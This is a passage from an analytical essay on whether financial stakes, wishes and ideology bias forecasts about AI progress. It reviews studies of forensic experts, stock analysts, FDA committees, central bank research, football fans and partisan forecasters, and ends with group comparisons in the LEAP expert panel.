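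The two sides' scores still overlapped a great deal. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) reports that in one case prosecution experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and defence experts from about 17 to 34. The researchers found no trait, such as inexperience, that identified the experts who had been swayed. The experts couldn't identify them either. Public-sector experts thought private practitioners were most at risk, and older experts blamed younger ones. For AI forecasts, this suggests that an analyst may be able to correct a group's average but has little basis for correcting one person's forecast, and that asking forecasters whether their shares affect them is probably not useful.

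Two limitations of the experiment matter for a correction. It had no neutral group, so a three-point gap could mean that the prosecution's experts went up by three, that the defence's went down by three, or anything in between. It also combined the fee with the hope of more work, the lawyer's opinions and the feeling of being on a team, so the results don't show how much the money contributed.

The gap is larger in real trials. Short cites an earlier study by Murrie and colleagues of 23 trials in Texas, where d was 1.03 on the Psychopathy Checklist. Selection may not explain all of the difference between this and the experimental effect, because experts in real cases also spend weeks with the lawyers and gather their own evidence, which could strengthen allegiance. But selection does occur. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*,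 surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take capital cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those 18 averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, compared with 3.3 among the 140 who would work for either side.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to the defence, the prosecution or the court, and asked them to rate the credibility of a child's statement about sexual abuse. The ratings did not differ significantly between sides, although participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement. Participants earned only five to seven euros and never met a lawyer, so they had less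 reason to favour their side than those in the American experiment.

Otzipka and Volbert also had half the participants compare rival hypotheses in a table, a method intelligence analysts use to avoid tunnel vision, but it made no significant difference. Short reminded people of an expert's duty to be impartial, which did not help either, though with only 38 participants she could have missed a modest effect. Telling forecasters to be objective is therefore a poor substitute for correcting their forecasts for personal stakes.

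### Stock analysts and their banks

Analysts at investment banks forecast companies' earnings and advise investors whether to buy or sell shares. The same banks earn fees by underwriting new shares, which means buying them from a company and reselling them to investors. A bank that has just underwritten a company's shares has an obvious reason to want its analysts to speak well of the company.

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that listed on US stock markets in 1990 and 1991. Soon after a company listed, its underwriters' analysts issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. Over the following year, shares that the other analysts recommended did about 13% better than those of companies of similar size, while shares that the underwriters' analysts recommended did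 about 5% worse.

This gap of 18 percentage points is more informative than a difference of opinion, because an underwriter examines a company closely before selling its shares. If underwriters recommended these shares more often because they knew more, their recommendations should have done better. AI forecasters seldom face such a check. Still, the returns do not show why the underwriters were wrong. A company may hire the bank that sincerely thinks most highly of it, and that bank's analysts would then be too optimistic even if fees did not influence them.

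Optimism also helps analysts' careers. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were more optimistic than average were more likely to make such a move. When analysts covered companies that their own firm had underwritten, accuracy mattered less for their careers and optimism mattered more. These results don't show that analysts changed their forecasts to advance their careers, since firms may have favored people who were already optimistic.

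In *Which types of analyst firms are more optimistic?*, Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) compared firms by how they funded their research. Analysts at firms with underwriting business were less optimistic than analysts at brokerages that did no underwriting, and those at the largest underwriters were among the least optimistic. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if underwriting business made analysts more optimistic. Cowen and colleagues suggest that big banks have reputations to protect, and that brokerages also have a reason to be optimistic because optimism persuades customers to trade.

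These results are compatible, because a bank can be cautious in general and still too generous to its own clients. The brokerages without underwriting business also had a stake, which a simple record of underwriting would have missed. An analyst of AI forecasts could make the same mistake by treating everyone outside the AI companies as neutral. A consultant who advises firms on adopting AI may own no shares in Anthropic but still sells more advice if clients think adoption is urgent.

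In April 2003, ten large banks agreed with US regulators to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate their analysts from their investment bankers. Analysts' pay could no longer depend on investment banking fees. This settlement and rules from 2002 weakened analysts' financial stake in their ratings, so researchers can compare ratings from before and after. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber et al., 2006) found that "buy" ratings fell from 74% of all ratings in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003. Share prices also collapsed in those years, so this fall alone is little evidence that the reforms changed analysts' ratings.

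*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan and colleagues, 2009) makes a better comparison, between analysts with and without business ties to the company. After the reforms, those with ties were no longer more likely to give optimistic recommendations, though they were still reluctant to give pessimistic ones. A falling market would have affected both groups, so the reforms probably removed part of a real bias. Recommendations as a whole also became less informative, perhaps partly because many banks had moved from five rating levels to three.

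### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for drug companies, so the FDA has much the same problem as someone assembling a panel on AI.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It compared members without financial ties to members with ties to the drug's sponsor (the company seeking approval), to its competitors, or to both. The last column below shows how each odds ratio would change a 50% chance of voting the sponsor's way.

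| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote favouring the sponsor | Chance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties produce a bias and that ties to several companies do not. This is plausible, because someone who works for the whole industry loses little by disappointing one client, but the evidence for the difference is weak. A calculation from the published p-values puts the gap between the odds ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 at only about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The advisory-board result is much larger, though it could partly reflect selection, since companies invite people who like their products.

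Other studies of the same committees had different results. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive relation between financial ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a significant negative one under a broader definition. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, used a statistical model to estimate each member's skill and bias separately. They found that members with industry ties were both more inclined to vote for a drug and more skilled, and that removing the ties would have changed the votes only slightly.

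An Act of Congress effectively kept people with financial conflicts off the FDA's advisory committees. An earlier version of Cooper and Golec's work, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reports that the members' average expertise then dropped sharply. A panel on AI that barred shareholders might lose even more expertise, because AI companies can keep their best models to themselves, while drug companies must show the committees their trial data.

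Members of the public can also speak at the meetings. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on members' votes, but consistently found that speakers with financial ties were more likely to testify in a drug's favour, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. The FDA chooses its committee members, whereas speakers largely choose themselves and usually have something they want to say, and companies sometimes pay for patients to attend. Published AI forecasts resemble the speakers' testimony, and answers from a fixed survey panel resemble the members' votes, so an analyst should expect stakes to be more strongly associated with the published forecasts.

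### Central banks judging their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large quantities of bonds to support their economies (quantitative easing, or QE). Economists at the central banks and at universities then tried to estimate how well it had worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compares the results of 54 of these studies.

On average, the studies estimated that the policy raised national output by 1.57% at the peak of its effect. Estimates from studies written entirely by central bank staff were 0.72 percentage points higher than those from studies with no central bank authors, after adjusting for the country and the number and experience of the authors. For the price level, the difference was 1.28 points, against an average effect of 1.42%. All the central bank papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, but only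 half of the academic papers did.

Fabo and colleagues also traced the careers of the central bank authors on a six-step scale of seniority. An increase of one standard deviation in the reported effect on output was associated with a later rise of about half a step, such as half the distance from economist to senior economist. Managers could also influence the research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% always reviewed papers before release.

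By contrast, the leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, opposed the policy, and its researchers found smaller effects than academics did. This is what we would expect if researchers lean towards their employers' views, but the result is statistically weak, and economists who disliked the policy may have preferred to work there. Fabo and colleagues also checked whether researchers judged their own bank's programme more favourably than other banks' programmes, and found no sign of it. Few studies covered more than one programme, so the check could easily have missed a difference.

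Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected that a few extreme estimates, all from central bank authors, had driven the result. When they used methods that give such estimates less influence, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, though they reported that the findings on positive language and careers held. Fabo and colleagues replied in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence* (2023) that the extreme estimates came from respectable and widely cited papers, so there was no reason to give them less influence. They estimated the gap at 152 points along the range of results and found that central bankers' estimates were higher at 151 of them, though most of these differences were not statistically significant.

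Both sides had stakes in this argument. Weale and Wieladek had worked at the Bank of England, and a paper they published while there is among the five that report the largest peak effects on output. Three of the four authors on the other side work at central banks, though their conclusion does not favor their employers.

The full gap matters more when averaging all 54 studies, and the smaller one when taking the median.

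The academics were not a neutral standard either, because journals prefer striking results. Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues (2025), in *The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices*, examined 409 studies of ordinary interest-rate changes and found that correcting for this preference cut the estimated effects by half or more. If both groups exaggerate, the gap between them is smaller than the central bankers' total error. An AI analyst who treats academics as unbiased could likewise underestimate the companies' bias, or overestimate it if the academics lean the other way.

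### The reward for standing out

Some forecasters gain by being different from others, whatever the event. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists whose employers value both accuracy and the publicity from making the year's best forecast.

Suppose 100 economists all believe growth next year has a 20% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 3%, and that those who forecast correctly share a prize equally. If everyone forecasts 2%, each person expects 0.5% of the prize. One person who switched to 3% would have a 30% chance of winning all of it. People therefore spread out until 20 forecast 1%, 50 forecast 2% and 30 forecast 3%. Everyone then expects 1% of the prize, and nobody gains by switching. Half the economists now publish a number they consider less likely than 2%, although all 100 have the same information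 and beliefs.

The mean of their forecasts is 2.1%, which equals the growth they expect on average, so the distortions cancel in this example. They would not cancel if the press cared more about some outcomes than others. If a correct forecast of 3% earned twice the prize, the numbers would settle at about 15, 38 and 46, and the mean would rise to 2.3%. Publicity about AI may be uneven in this way, since correctly predicting AGI in 2027 would make someone much more famous than correctly predicting that nothing remarkable would happen.

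Laster and colleagues tested their model on twenty years of forecasts of US economic growth. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many economists departed from it repeatedly, often in the same direction each year. Independent forecasters, who depend most on publicity, departed furthest. But they may also have used different methods, and we cannot tell from the data whether any of them privately believed a number closer to the average.

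People with less secure jobs can have the opposite incentive. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, and that they stayed closer to the consensus. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) similarly found that economists made more extreme forecasts as they became older and better established. Among AI forecasters, a famous founder might therefore exaggerate a disagreement, while a junior researcher might hide one. An anonymous survey should weaken both incentives.

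### How far this applies to AI

Personal stakes can probably influence answers more when the question is vague. The same psychologists showed a stronger effect on the Psychopathy Checklist, which requires more judgement, than on the Static-99R. Short also describes a small experiment by McAuliff and Arter (2016) in which experts sided with their employers mainly when the evidence was not blatantly flawed. "When will AGI arrive?" requires a lot of judgement too, because each forecaster can decide what counts as AGI. Litt and Besiroglu's bet about the *Annals of Mathematics* left less to interpretation because it had a named standard, a cost limit and a judge.

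Slow feedback is another reason to expect larger distortions in AI forecasts than in forecasts from some of these fields. Companies announce their earnings every quarter, so a stock analyst's mistakes soon become visible, and Hong and Kubik found that accuracy helped analysts' careers. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2040 can benefit from the forecast for years before anyone can check it. This argument is weaker for forecasts about the next year, which increasingly cover substantial events.

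AI executives, fund managers and campaigners often have pay that depends on what other people believe. In an economic model by Crawford and Sobel (1982), which Valsecchi (2018) summarises in *Learning from Experts*, an expert knows the truth but wants the listener to act as if it were different, and the listener knows this. The expert can then convey only a rough range. Suppose every probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely to be the right one, and the expert always wants the listener's estimate to be 10 points too high. At best, the expert can credibly say "below 30%" or "above 30%", which the listener should read as 15% or 65%. An expert who knows the right figure is 30% would like the listener to believe 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Any finer report would tempt the expert to exaggerate. By this logic, an analyst should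 treat an executive's public "72%" as little more than "high", and subtracting 10 points from it would give a false sense of precision.

This model does not apply to anonymous surveys, and the forensic experiment applies only partly. The experts in the experiment had a client who wanted a particular answer and might hire them again, whereas nobody checks what an engineer wrote in an anonymous survey. But shares worth millions of dollars give the engineer a much stronger reason for wishful thinking than a $400 fee, and people can think wishfully even when nobody pays them.

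The biggest difference between AI and these fields is that people inside AI companies know things outsiders don't. The psychologists all read the same files, and economists inside and outside central banks could study mostly the same published statistics. A gap between insiders and outsiders is therefore weaker evidence of bias in AI forecasting than it would be in those fields.

None of these studies gives a standard amount to subtract from AI forecasts, comparable to the margin governments add to the estimated costs of public projects. If AI forecasters' probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the values of d from the forensic experiment, 0.14 to 0.85, would correspond to gaps of roughly 3 to 17 points. These gaps are between two opposed sides, so each side's distance from a neutral forecaster could be half as large. An analyst who believes stakes account for a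 40-point gap needs stronger evidence than these fields provide.

| Study | Stake | Direction | Size | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues | Working for prosecution or defence | Towards the hiring side | d of 0.55 to 0.85 on the subjective instrument, 0.14 to 0.42 on the factual one | Random assignment |
| Michaely and Womack | Bank underwrote the shares | Too favourable | Recommended shares returned 18 points less over a year | Comparison with later returns |
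| Hong and Kubik | Promotion | Rewards optimism | Stronger for companies the firm underwrote | Career records, adjusted for accuracy |
| Cowen and colleagues | Firm does underwriting | Less optimistic | Among the lowest optimism at the largest underwriters | Comparison between firms |
| Kadan and colleagues | Bank has business with the company | Too favourable before the reforms | Extra optimism disappeared, reluctance to criticise remained | Before and after the reforms |
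| Pham-Kanter | Ties to a drug's sponsor | Towards the sponsor | Odds ratio 1.49, or 4.97 for advisory boards; 1.16 with ties to competitors too | Voting records |
| Fabo and colleagues | Job at a central bank | Larger benefits from the bank's policy | 0.72 points on an average of 1.57%, less than half that when outliers count for less | Comparison of 54 studies |
| Laster and colleagues | Publicity | Away from the consensus, up or down | Largest among independent forecasters | Model and twenty years of forecasts |

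## Evidence on wishes and ideology

Forecasters can care about an outcome even when they earn nothing from it and, as in an anonymous survey, get no reward for a particular answer. A researcher with a sick parent may hope that AI will speed up medicine, and someone else may fear that it will cause human extinction. Experiments offer the best evidence on whether such feelings change forecasts, because in ordinary life wishes and expectations are correlated for several reasons.

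Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their candidate to win. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) explains why a survey like this does not establish desirability bias. Thinking a candidate is able may lead voters both to support him and to expect him to win, and some people start supporting whoever seems to be winning. An AI researcher may likewise want advanced AI partly because they think it is achievable. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which the researchers had varied what people wanted.

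They also left out events that the participants could influence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and can reasonably expect a better result. Similarly, the head of a large AI company who wants human-level AI by 2029 can spend billions of dollars on it, and so may be partly right to forecast an earlier date because of that wish, while an outsider with the same wish has no such reason.

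### Guesses and probabilities

Most of the experiments in the review used games of chance. Typically, people knew what share of the cards in a pack were marked and predicted whether they would draw a marked one. In some rounds a marked card won them points or money, and in others it lost them some. Across 12 groups with 841 people in total, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. At that ratio, if 40% of people predict a marked card when it would lose them money, about 60% predict it when it would win them money.

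When researchers asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead, the average effect was almost exactly zero. One likely reason is that anyone who knows that half the cards are marked can answer 50%. If they have to predict yes or no, they have no basis for choosing, so they may pick the outcome they want. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) call this biased guessing in *The desirability bias in predictions*, and their five experiments supported this explanation.

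Forecasters cannot work out the exact probability of an AI outcome as they could for a draw from a pack of cards. Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on events more realistic than card draws, such as contests between people, and could calculate an effect for five of them. On average, wanting an outcome raised its stated probability by 0.20 standard deviations. If an AI panel's forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of that size would shift a forecast by 4 points.

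Results varied a lot between experiments. In one pair of experiments, people assigned to arbitrary teams rated their own team's chances at darts 3 to 10 points higher than their opponents did. In Krizan and Windschitl's own quiz experiment, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, with no overall bias.

Another experiment offered people $15 if a particular contestant won a game of estimating numbers of dots. The prize did not affect the predictions of people who had seen none of the game. But among people who learned who had won the first round, those who would get the prize if that contestant won the game became more optimistic. Wishes may therefore affect predictions only when people have some evidence to interpret. AI forecasters have plenty, since new test results come out almost every week and most can be interpreted in more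 than one way.

Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people's wishes influence their predictions less when they know someone will check the answer. Wishful thinking should therefore distort a forecast about next year less than one about 2045.

### Football fans

A prize of a few dollars may be too small to show how a strong wish affects people's predictions. Football fans are useful to study because they care intensely about results they cannot control, and bookmakers' odds give a good estimate of the real chances.

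Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, asked American football fans to predict games throughout the 2008 season, and analysed predictions from the 386 who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys. The fans predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time, although these teams won exactly half their games. After adjusting for team strength and how well the fans knew the teams, the researchers found that fans were still 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite. Fans also became more optimistic in weeks when they wanted a win more, so a fixed high opinion of the team cannot explain the whole effect.

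Over the season, the fans got better at telling which games their team would win, but they were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. Someone who forecasts AI might also learn a lot from each year's results and still be biased in the same direction.

The bias was largest for evenly matched games. When the bookmakers' figures implied a 50% chance of winning, about 70% of a team's fans predicted a win. The fans were choosing a winner, and a small bias is enough to decide a close choice, so the 20-point gap does not measure how much a typical fan overestimated the probability.

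Massey and colleagues paid at most $3.50 a week for accuracy, plus a $50 prize for the best forecaster, so some fans may have picked their team out of loyalty. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) therefore offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting a single game. Of those whose team was playing, 81.0% picked it for $5 and 75.7% picked it for $50. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out that the larger payment reduced the share by as much as 13 points.

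The optimism remained even among the 313 people who said they were extremely motivated to be accurate and genuinely believed their prediction. Simmons and Massey concluded that most of the optimism was sincere, though a few fans probably picked their team without believing it would win. *Not by desire alone* cites the $50 result as one reason to take desirability bias more seriously than the 2007 review did.

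We can roughly convert this result into probabilities. On average, fans gave the team they predicted would win about a 72% chance. If those who picked against their own team were as confident as the rest, fans on average gave their own team about a 63% chance, when the real chances were close to even. That is a bias of a little over 10 points among people with a strong attachment.

Expert knowledge may not prevent optimism bias. *Optimism bias in fans and sports reporters* (2015) reports that ESPN reporters assigned to a team were also too optimistic about it, while fans were too pessimistic about teams they disliked. The reporters may have grown fond of their teams or relied too much on what the teams told them. Either could also happen to a journalist who covers a single AI company.

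### Gains assigned at random

Fans choose their teams, so they may differ from other people in ways that no adjustment captures. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 145 Oxford students a financial interest in the price of wheat. "Farmers" earned more if the price ended high, and "Bakers" earned more if it ended low. Both groups studied the same price charts, predicted a later price and earned a bonus for accuracy.

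The Farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average than the Bakers', a gap of about 4% of the range of possible prices. Neither group had better information, and a rise in the wheat price did not reflect on anyone's abilities. The participants also had no arguments to read, so the gap cannot come from remembering one side's arguments better, as it might among people who play one side in a mock lawsuit. Like the forensic experiment, this one had no neutral group against which to measure how far each side moved.

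The gap was £635 on the six charts the students found most uncertain and £269 on the other six. A larger bonus for accuracy did not reduce it. The gap was also larger among confident students (£628) than among less confident ones (£276), though this difference could be due to chance. An analyst should therefore be careful about giving confident forecasters extra weight.

The main result may not be reliable. When Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) tried to replicate it, they found instead that people were slightly pessimistic about outcomes that would benefit them. The laboratory evidence that hope of a gain raises people's forecasts is therefore weaker than the football studies suggest.

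Wishful thinking can also spread to people who do not share the wish. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) reports two experiments with laboratory markets in which some people bet heavily on the outcomes they wanted. Their bets made it look as if they had more favourable information than they did. Other traders adjusted their beliefs in response, so trading made wishful thinking worse. This is a reason to be cautious about treating investment in AI as a sign that investors have good evidence of fast progress, since some may only be hopeful, or copying others who are. Forsythe (1999) found a smaller effect in similar markets, where traders put higher probabilities on the events they preferred but relative prices still matched the predicted values closely on average.

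### How fear can push both ways

The clearest laboratory evidence concerns outcomes that people fear. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 people. In the simplest, people briefly saw a striped patch and said whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of the two directions, they had a one-in-three chance of getting a mild electric shock within eight seconds. Their answers had no effect on the shock, and they earned a bonus for being right. Other experiments used different patterns and threatened people with losing money.

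In the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones, so they were worse at recognizing the patterns they feared. The researchers varied which pattern was threatening, so a tendency to answer "left" cannot explain the gap. The gap was wider when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

Increasing the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but had no statistically significant effect on the bias. Larger bonuses for accuracy reduced the bias only in a task where people could check their answer by counting dots, and then only for some of those who counted. Forecasters cannot check a prediction about 2040 this way. These results also suggest that an analyst should not assume that a forecaster with $40 million at stake is 40 times as biased as one with $1 million.

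The fifth experiment described the same payments as losses to some people and as gains to others. The loss group was 14 percentage points more accurate when the truth was harmless. The gain group was about 5 points more accurate when the truth was disappointing, much as in the failed replication of Mayraz's study. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some people in the gain group hedged by answering "no gain", so that they would at least earn the accuracy bonus if they gained nothing else. People who enjoy taking risks have less reason to hedge, and they were not clearly more accurate when the truth was disappointing.

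Dread can also raise a forecast, because some people prepare for bad news by expecting it. Engelmann and colleagues measured this tendency, called defensive pessimism, with statements such as "I often start out expecting the worst". People who agreed more with these statements showed less wishful thinking, though the relationship was statistically clear only after the researchers excluded people who found the instructions difficult.

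Most people in the experiments leaned away from the feared answer, but some leaned towards it. These differences were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two halves of each person's trials. So if one person who dreads extinction from AI puts the risk at 1% and another puts it at 30%, dread may have shifted their estimates in opposite directions. This supports the "unclear" entries for personal fears on the record sheet.

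Fear may not lower the average forecast of every group. People who cope with fear by not thinking about it are unlikely to join an AI safety organisation, so its staff may include unusually many people who cope by expecting the worst. A threat that lasts eight seconds is also very different from one that lasts decades.

### Professionals with political views

Ideology differs from a simple wish because it includes beliefs about how the world works. Over nearly two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that whether they were on the left or the right made little difference to their accuracy.

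Experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than whether they were on the left or right. Tetlock called experts who explained most events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The hedgehogs were less accurate, especially when they made long-range forecasts in their own specialty. For AI, this suggests paying less attention to which camp a forecaster belongs to, and more to whether they explain everything with a single theory, such as the power of larger models or the limits of current ones. But the left and right could have been similarly accurate and still biased, since two groups can make equally large errors in opposite directions.

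Later studies looked for such errors by comparing professionals doing the same task. Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2021), in *Partisan Professionals*, used US voter records to find the party of corporate credit rating analysts. Analysts whose party did not hold the presidency lowered ratings more often than analysts whose party did. The study compared analysts covering the same company in the same quarter, so differences between companies cannot explain the result. A permanent difference in temperament between Republicans and Democrats cannot explain it either, because the more pessimistic side changed with the president.

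Economists show a similar pattern. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025), Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert linked participants in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to their political affiliations. When the president was a Republican, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher relative to Democratic forecasters. They were also less accurate at those times, which suggests that the gap did not come from better information. Forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates showed no such gap. Kay and colleagues suggest that growth is harder to predict, so forecasters rely more on what they already believe. The date of human-level AI is much harder to predict than next year's growth.

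Ideology can also influence the evidence that forecasters read. George Borjas and Nate Breznau, in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2024), studied 71 research teams that were given the same data and asked to estimate whether immigration changes public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it. They reached these results by analysing the data differently, for example by including different countries and years. Other researchers in the project gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

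However, an earlier analysis of the same project, which Breznau and colleagues published in 2022, found that the researchers' prior beliefs and expertise explained very little of the variation in results. A small bias can still matter when results are combined, because the other variation partly averages out. People who extrapolate AI progress face similar choices about which tests to include and which curve to fit, so two teams could honestly publish dates ten years apart from the same data.

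### Bias or different starting points

A more charitable explanation for many of these gaps between professionals is that people who start with different beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and can even disagree about how good the evidence is.

Suppose an enthusiast thinks there is an 80% chance that AI already speeds up AI research a great deal, and a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance. A new study reports a large speed-up. Before seeing the result, both thought the study had a 70% chance of being sound. They agreed that a sound study would get the right answer and an unsound one would be equally likely to report either answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the following results.

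| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large speed-up, before the study | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a large speed-up, after the study | 96% | 59% |
| Chance that the study is sound, before the result | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after the result | 79% | 48% |

The sceptic now trusts the study much less than the enthusiast does, and neither has done anything wrong, because a surprising result is a legitimate reason to suspect a mistake. It would be unfair for an analyst to treat the sceptic's doubts as motivated reasoning, or to excuse a sceptic who stayed at 20%, since the study should bring the two closer together on the assumptions both accepted in advance.

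Tetlock used this idea to test his experts. He asked them beforehand how likely various events would be if their own view of a situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he could calculate how much each expert should have revised their confidence in their own view. After outcomes that counted against their view, foxes made about three-fifths of the revision they should have, and hedgehogs about a fifth. If the sceptic in the example behaved like a hedgehog, he would end at about 28% instead of 59%. Different starting points cannot explain the shortfall, because the calculation already includes them. But the cause could be pride or habit rather than a wish for any particular outcome.

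Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2024) tests motivated reasoning more directly. Thaler asked Americans factual questions on political topics such as crime and immigration, and had them give answers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. He then showed them a message saying the truth was higher, or lower, than their answer, and asked whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they had considered both directions equally likely, the direction of the message gave them no reason to trust or distrust it, whatever they believed beforehand. They still trusted messages more when the messages suited their politics.

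The same method could work for AI. If a forecaster's median date for some milestone is 2032, an analyst could tell the forecaster that an unnamed source puts it earlier, or later, and ask how trustworthy the source seems. A group that consistently trusted sources with earlier dates more than sources with later ones would show a preference that its prior beliefs could not justify.

Random assignment, as in Mayraz's experiment, also separates the two explanations, because people given a stake at random start with the same beliefs on average. Comparing partisans who rate the same company doesn't separate them, because a Republican analyst may sincerely think that Republican policies help companies and so become more pessimistic under a Democrat. The study by Kay and colleagues has the same limitation, although its accuracy results suggest that the forecasters' beliefs were wrong, whatever their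 origin.

When correcting an aggregate, the cause of a group's error matters less than its size. If the group's dates are five years too early, moving them five years later helps equally whether the group was hopeful or had misjudged how hard the problem was. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because shared evidence should gradually bring together people who started with different views, but may have little effect on people who interpret each new result to suit their hopes.

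### Hopes for a longer life or a transformed future

No experiment can randomly assign people to hope that AI will cure ageing, and there is little direct evidence on such hopes. The closest example comes from biostasis, the practice of preserving people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of the 46 practitioners they invited. They expected this group to be more optimistic than scientists in general because of who chooses such work.

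Most of the 22 nevertheless thought that preserving a whole mammal and provably reversing the process was decades away, and that doing so with a human would take even longer, if it ever happened. Eight did not know when a major regulator would first approve a preservation procedure for medical use. The most common answer among the rest was between 2060 and 2100.

These answers show that people with a strong personal hope do not always predict early dates. But the survey had no comparison group, so even these dates could be optimistic. Late dates also matter little to this particular hope, since a preserved person can wait. Wishful thinking would be more likely to bring forward the forecast of someone who is counting on AI to cure a disease in time. A separate and more direct test of wishful thinking is whether forecasters tend to predict that advanced AI will arrive within their own lifetimes.

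The laboratory results do not settle the matter either, because their implications depend on whether people see a longer life as a gain or as escape from a loss. If they see it as a gain, the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues suggest little wishful thinking, or even some pessimism. If they think mainly about death, the same experiments suggest they will resist the conclusion that AI will come too late to prevent it. Hope for a transformed society may be closer to a political commitment, in which case the studies of professionals would be a better guide.

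Until there is better evidence, a reasonable starting estimate is that an ordinary wish shifts a probability by about 4 percentage points and a passionate one by a little over 10. The smaller figure comes from five small experiments and the larger from a rough calculation about football. An analyst can't use either figure to work out how many years to add to a timeline. The effect on AI forecasts could be larger, because the evidence about AI is ambiguous and the answers may take decades to check. It could also be close to zero for people who protect themselves against disappointment.

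## Testing AI forecasts for the effect of stakes

Studies of courts, banks and football fans suggest how large a bias could be, but they cannot show whether AI forecasters are biased. An analyst can test for bias by comparing groups with different stakes, comparing one person's forecasts before and after a stake changes, or checking whether people revise their forecasts against their own interest when the evidence points that way. Most of the available evidence comes from comparing groups.

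### Comparing professions in the LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of LEAP, a forecasting panel that the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters, who had top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants predicted, for example, what share of American working hours AI would assist in 2030. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, whatever they predict, and can win prizes for accuracy.

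If stakes had a large effect, the industry group should have expected faster progress than the others. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four expert groups on each forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant more progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) differed significantly at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues describe the result as similar to chance and conclude that the groups largely expect the same future, despite the popular belief that economists are sceptics and company employees are enthusiasts.

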